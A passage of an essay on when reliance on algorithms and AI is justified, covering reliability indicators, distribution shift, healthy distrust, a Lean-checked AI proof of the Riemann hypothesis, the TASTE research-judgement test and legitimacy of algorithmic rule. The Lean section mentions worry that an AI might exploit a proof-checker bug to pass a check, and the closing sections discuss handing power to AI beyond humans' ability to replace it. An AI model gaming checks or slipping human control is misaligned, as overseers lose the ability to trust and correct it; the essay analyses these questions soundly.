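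He compares algorithms to microscopes. Scientists rely on a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can dispute what they report. An opaque algorithm can earn reliance in a similar way, from evidence outside the algorithm. Durán calls such evidence "reliability indicators" and puts them in three groups:

- technical performance, such as low error rates, tests against real data and the past success of similar methods
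- scientific practice, meaning how well the developers have built expert knowledge and accepted theories into the algorithm
- social scrutiny, such as debate, replication and further experiments by other researchers.

His main example is BenevolentAI, a system researchers used to look for existing drugs that might help people with COVID-19. It picked out baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The system used a search method with a good record, and its developers had built in known links between diseases, genes and drugs. Other scientists then warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The original team largely agreed, and later laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. The debate therefore helped to establish which patients the recommendation applied to, and the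 system's accuracy alone could not have established this.

Indicators can also reveal that an algorithm is unreliable. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of faults in its software. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent an overdose if the software failed. An inspector could have noticed these problems without finding the faults that caused the overdoses.

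### Accurate but unjustified

An algorithm can perform well in tests and still fail Durán's standard. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs, some of which showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. Given one photograph from each group, it would rate the convicted or wanted person as more likely to be a criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not just memorised the photographs. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

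Durán denies that the researchers were justified in believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face. What counts as a crime depends on the law, and the network had no connection to any research on why people commit crimes. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis" and rejects the idea that it is an objective reading of the data. Developers can often select the data and tune the settings until the accuracy looks impressive.

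But if the network could classify new faces correctly, it would produce true outputs most of the time, which is Durán's own definition of reliability. A reliabilist can answer that the lack of a theory is a reason to doubt that the accuracy will last. Without a good reason to expect faces to reveal convictions, it is more likely that the two sets of photographs differed in some other way, such as where they came from. A network that had learned this difference would be useless for classifying people in the street.

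Durán also allows an exception when a good enough check can make up for an algorithm's lack of theory. If a program with no medical knowledge built into it suggested a drug, researchers would not be justified in believing the suggestion at first, but they could be after clinical trials.

### When conditions change

The most serious objection to relying on a tested algorithm is that its record may be a poor guide to how it will perform in new conditions. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and Durán describes it as successful in the United States, though he notes reports that the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. This doesn't prove that the doctors were right, but the American results clearly couldn't establish whether Watson's recommendations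 were right in those countries.

A simple example shows how accuracy can fall although the program stays the same. Suppose a program diagnoses the common form of a disease correctly in 95% of patients and the rare form in 55%. If 5% of a hospital's patients have the rare form, the program's overall accuracy there is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 55% = 93%.

At another hospital, where half the patients have the rare form, it is

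0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 55% = 75%.

The second hospital would be wrong to rely on the figure of 93%, even though it is a correct result from a fair test.

Relying on an algorithm can change the conditions that made its predictions correct. Durán cites a model that correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a low risk of dying. Their risk was low because of the care that patients with asthma received. If a hospital had used the score to decide who needed less care, it would have taken away the care that kept those patients safe, making the prediction false.

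Defining reliability as a tendency doesn't solve this problem, because people still have to estimate the tendency from past cases. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally and that any judgement of its reliability is provisional. Relying on it is then justified only for a particular use, among people like those in the tests, and while someone keeps checking that the conditions still hold.

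Reliability is much harder to establish for general-purpose AI. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that people use language models far beyond the purposes they were trained for, so the usual notion of reliability no longer applies. A hospital can test a model on 1,000 scans, but there is no comparable sample of everything people might ask a chatbot.

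### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust can be the right response even to a system that passes every test. By "healthy distrust" they mean a justified wariness, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular way of using AI. In their example, a health insurer uses a score that estimates a person's risk of many illnesses, and raises premiums for people with high scores or refuses to cover them. Independent agencies have certified the score, but a customer may still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer would profit from overestimating the risk, even if it doesn't do so.

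They use a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to explain why the insurer and the customer see the score differently. People take a risk when the possible harm comes from their own decision, and face a danger when it comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the score, while the customer, who had no say, faces a danger. The customer therefore doesn't have to accept the evidence that satisfies the insurer, because a wrong score would harm them in different ways.

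Healthy distrust needs a basis. A doctor, for instance, can reasonably doubt an AI diagnosis by relying on experience with the disease. Many people lack the knowledge to doubt a system well, and others can't act on their doubts because their employer or a welfare office requires them to use it. Paaßen and colleagues therefore accept that individual distrust is a limited remedy and that institutions and regulators often have to act instead.

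They also consider the harm of delay, since people who distrust a useful system lose its benefits. They reply that the record of discrimination and data theft justifies taking time to deliberate about new uses of AI. That is reasonable for a new use, but it doesn't establish when to stop deliberating. Their definition includes a feeling that something is wrong, so it also needs a way to tell a warning from a prejudice. In the distrustful customer's case, other people can check the feeling by examining the insurer's financial incentive.

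### Comparing a machine with the real alternative

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, give more weight to the downsides of refusing to use AI. They describe two extreme narratives: sociotechnical dogmatism, the belief that technology will solve society's problems, and sociotechnical scepticism, an emphasis on the harm it does. They stress that few people fully accept a strong version of either. They favour sociotechnical pragmatism, which means judging each system by whether it advances specific goals in a specific setting.

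On this view, anyone assessing an algorithm has to ask what would happen without it. The alternative is often bureaucratic rules, which can be cruder than an algorithm, rather than a wise and attentive human. Watson and colleagues cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on policies such as housing vouchers. Officials commonly sort applicants into a few priority categories and treat everyone in a category as equally needy. A predictive algorithm could distinguish between applicants in the same category and might reduce inequality, though Johnson and Zhang don't claim it would always be better.

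Pragmatism is useful for a housing office that has decided what its vouchers are for. When people disagree about that, Watson and colleagues call for democratic deliberation about ends, and then for evidence about how to achieve them. In doing so, they clearly reject the values claim, the idea that data can settle questions of value as well as fact.

They are less patient with people who oppose AI on principle, and say this position makes no sense in pragmatist terms. But a principle may be about who should decide rather than about the consequences. Paaßen and colleagues give as one reason for distrusting the insurer's score that a machine should perhaps never make such serious decisions. Someone who believes this can accept all the evidence about the score's benefits and still object.

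### Sorting decisions by two questions

Much of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of decision alike. Decisions differ in whether anyone can check the answer independently of the machine, and in whether the people concerned agree on the goals. Here is an example of each combination.

| | People agree on the ends | People disagree about the ends |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer can be checked** | Whether a mathematical proof is correct | What an insurer should charge, given an accurate risk score |
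| **The answer is hard to check** | Which research proposal is more promising | How to govern a society |

Both questions are matters of degree. A check can also be possible without anyone carrying it out. Payslips could have disproved many of Robodebt's demands, but the department had largely stopped asking employers for pay details.

### A proof that nobody has read

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero. It limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from what mathematicians expect, and thousands of published results assume it.

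*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. A version in ordinary prose had run past 250,000 pages, and reading it at 20 pages a day would take about 34 years.

If a proof is written in Lean, people can know that the theorem is true without reading the proof. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI model wrote the step.

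Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about such a proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the day after the release, with good answers to all four questions. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

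Nobody had to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for the result. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which gave some reason for suspicion, but a company's motives can't make a false proof pass these checks. A 940-page draft proof by a human author appeared the same day, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

Proof checkers are programs too, and they can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem, but Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to.

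Using several checkers reduces this danger. If three checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults were unrelated, the chance of all three accepting it would be one in a million. But programmers can make the same mistake independently, so Breitner built a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. People still have to rely on a few small, well-studied programs and a definition that experts have read, but not on 17 million lines of code.

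Once the checks are complete, nobody needs further reasons to believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the sufficiency claim holds for that question. But mathematicians also want to know why it is true, and Maier observed a few days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end.

The difference between being correct and being understood was already clear in October, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, first thought the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". A referee might have rejected it for that reason, but the proof came with a version that Lean could check.

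### Judging research proposals

A research funder might have a clear aim, such as making AI safer, and still find it hard to tell which of two proposals will do more to achieve it. Carrying out both projects to compare their results would take several years, and a good idea might still fail because of bad luck.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could make this kind of judgement. The models had to choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs, all about AI safety. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below 50%.

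With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result in August is weak evidence that the model had any skill. The gap between the models and the humans is harder to attribute to chance. The rerun gives no sign that newer models are better at this task, although they have improved greatly at mathematics.

The test measures agreement with experts, which is a proxy for judging research well. Suppose the experts' choices are right 80% of the time. A model that was always right would then agree with them in only 80% of pairs, and would score no higher than a model that was sometimes wrong but shared many of the experts' mistakes. If AI becomes better than people at this kind of judgement, tests like *TASTE* won't show it clearly.

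A second AI would not be an independent check on the answers if it made similar mistakes to the first. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) warn that AI systems reviewing each other's research could form an echo chamber that reinforces errors. They also expect human reviewers to struggle when they can't follow the methods behind an AI's results.

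A funder could still learn something by choosing half its projects with a model and half with a panel, then comparing the results after several years. Until then, it would have to rely on the indirect evidence that Durán describes. That evidence doesn't support letting the model choose alone, and the *TASTE* results count against doing so, at least for research on AI safety.

### How long the gap might last

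Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers, whereas feedback on a research strategy is slow and disputed. Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens.

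Other forecasters expect AI to master open-ended work soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

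The AI Futures Project's forecast is hard to reconcile with a gap that keeps growing, since top experts' work includes judging research. Recent progress in mathematics supports expecting fast improvement, but mathematics is also the field where work is easiest to check. The *TASTE* results fit Kapoor and his co-authors' view better, though they come from one small test.

Even if the fastest forecast is right, an institution has to find out whether a particular system has good judgement before relying on it. An AI could become an excellent judge of research in 2027 and take until 2032 to build a record that proved it. A funder that waited for the record would lose five years of better decisions, while one that didn't wait would be relying on the system's performance at other tasks.

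### An accurate score for a disputed purpose

By contrast, the accuracy of the insurer's risk score is fairly easy to check, because the insurer can compare the score's predictions with customers' later medical bills. But better predictions don't determine what the insurer should charge.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and correctly predicts that 900 of them will cost £400 each next year and the other 100 will cost £2,000 each, for a total of £560,000. The insurer could charge each customer their own expected cost, or charge everyone £560. Both methods cover the bills. With the flat charge, each healthier customer pays £160 more and each sicker customer pays £1,440 less.

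People who think premiums should reflect risk will prefer the first method, and people who think the healthy should help pay for the sick will prefer the second, even when they agree on every prediction. A more accurate score may make the conflict worse, because an insurer that couldn't tell its customers' risks apart would have to charge them all the same.

Conflicts between measures of fairness have the same structure. Watson and colleagues quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who argue that any model that makes the best available trade-off between error and unfairness gives each a relative weight, whether or not its designers state those weights. A machine can predict the insurer's costs and apply a pricing rule once people have agreed on one, but predictive accuracy doesn't give anyone the right to set that rule.

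### Accurate but illegitimate

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) argues that rule by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy", can be illegitimate even when its decisions are good. Public decisions bind people who disagree with them, and Danaher holds that such decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand the reasons behind them. If governments depend on algorithms too complex to follow, people lose much of their ability to do either.

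Danaher models this on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Even if some people know better than others what a society should do, it doesn't follow that they may command everyone else. Estlund's reply to such an expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and the same question applies to a machine.

This makes opacity more of a problem in government than in science. A patient can benefit from a drug even if nobody can follow the search that found it, and Durán's indicators may justify the belief that it works. But if a government stops someone's benefits, that person has a claim to reasons they can understand and dispute. Evidence that the system is usually right doesn't give them those reasons.

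One reply is that legitimacy also depends on results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes "input legitimacy", which comes from people's participation, from "output legitimacy", which comes from solving their problems effectively. A government that consults everybody but lets its hospitals collapse fails its citizens. If an algorithm would save many lives, a government that refuses it for the sake of participation also has to justify that choice, especially to the people who would die as a result.

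Danaher considers resisting algorithmic rule, but thinks this could mean giving up real benefits. He also considers accommodating it, for example through human review or technology that would help people keep up with the machines. He doubts that either approach would succeed without sacrificing other things people value about collective decisions.

Few voters could follow the models that a central bank uses to set interest rates, but many accept its authority. Elected politicians usually set its basic goals, such as keeping inflation low, and can change them by law. Anyone can also see later how much prices have risen. An opaque algorithm with a similar mandate might be legitimate for the same reasons. But without an agreed goal, people would disagree about whether its results were good, so the results could not establish its right to rule.

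### Governing a society and driving a car

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans). On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

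Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

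Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is a good one, and it doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Driving can kill people, but the passenger chooses the destination, nearly everyone agrees that the car should arrive without hurting anyone, and regulators can count the crashes. A government has to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and nobody can rerun a country's history to see whether a different policy would have been better.

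The appeal to results is weakest for these decisions. Somebody who wants AI to govern could argue that people already make them badly and that a superintelligent AI would make them better. But people would have to judge the AI's results by standards they disagree about, and its answers might be too complex to check. If the AI turned out to be wrong, people might also have given up the power to replace it.

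The boundary between completing a task and governing is less clear than the car example suggests. A program that times one set of traffic lights is completing a task. If a city lets the same program control every junction, the program also decides whether buses should wait for cars and which neighbourhoods get the heavy traffic. Similarly, a bank's model can decide each loan as a separate task, but together its decisions determine who in a town can buy a house.

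A general promise to keep humans in charge therefore does not settle which decisions can be automated. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all develop AI that can carry out tasks for people, and each could keep such a promise while its customers automated thousands of small decisions that together set a policy. The city could prevent this by having its council vote on how much priority to give buses, publishing the program's effect on each neighbourhood, and keeping staff who can run the lights without it.
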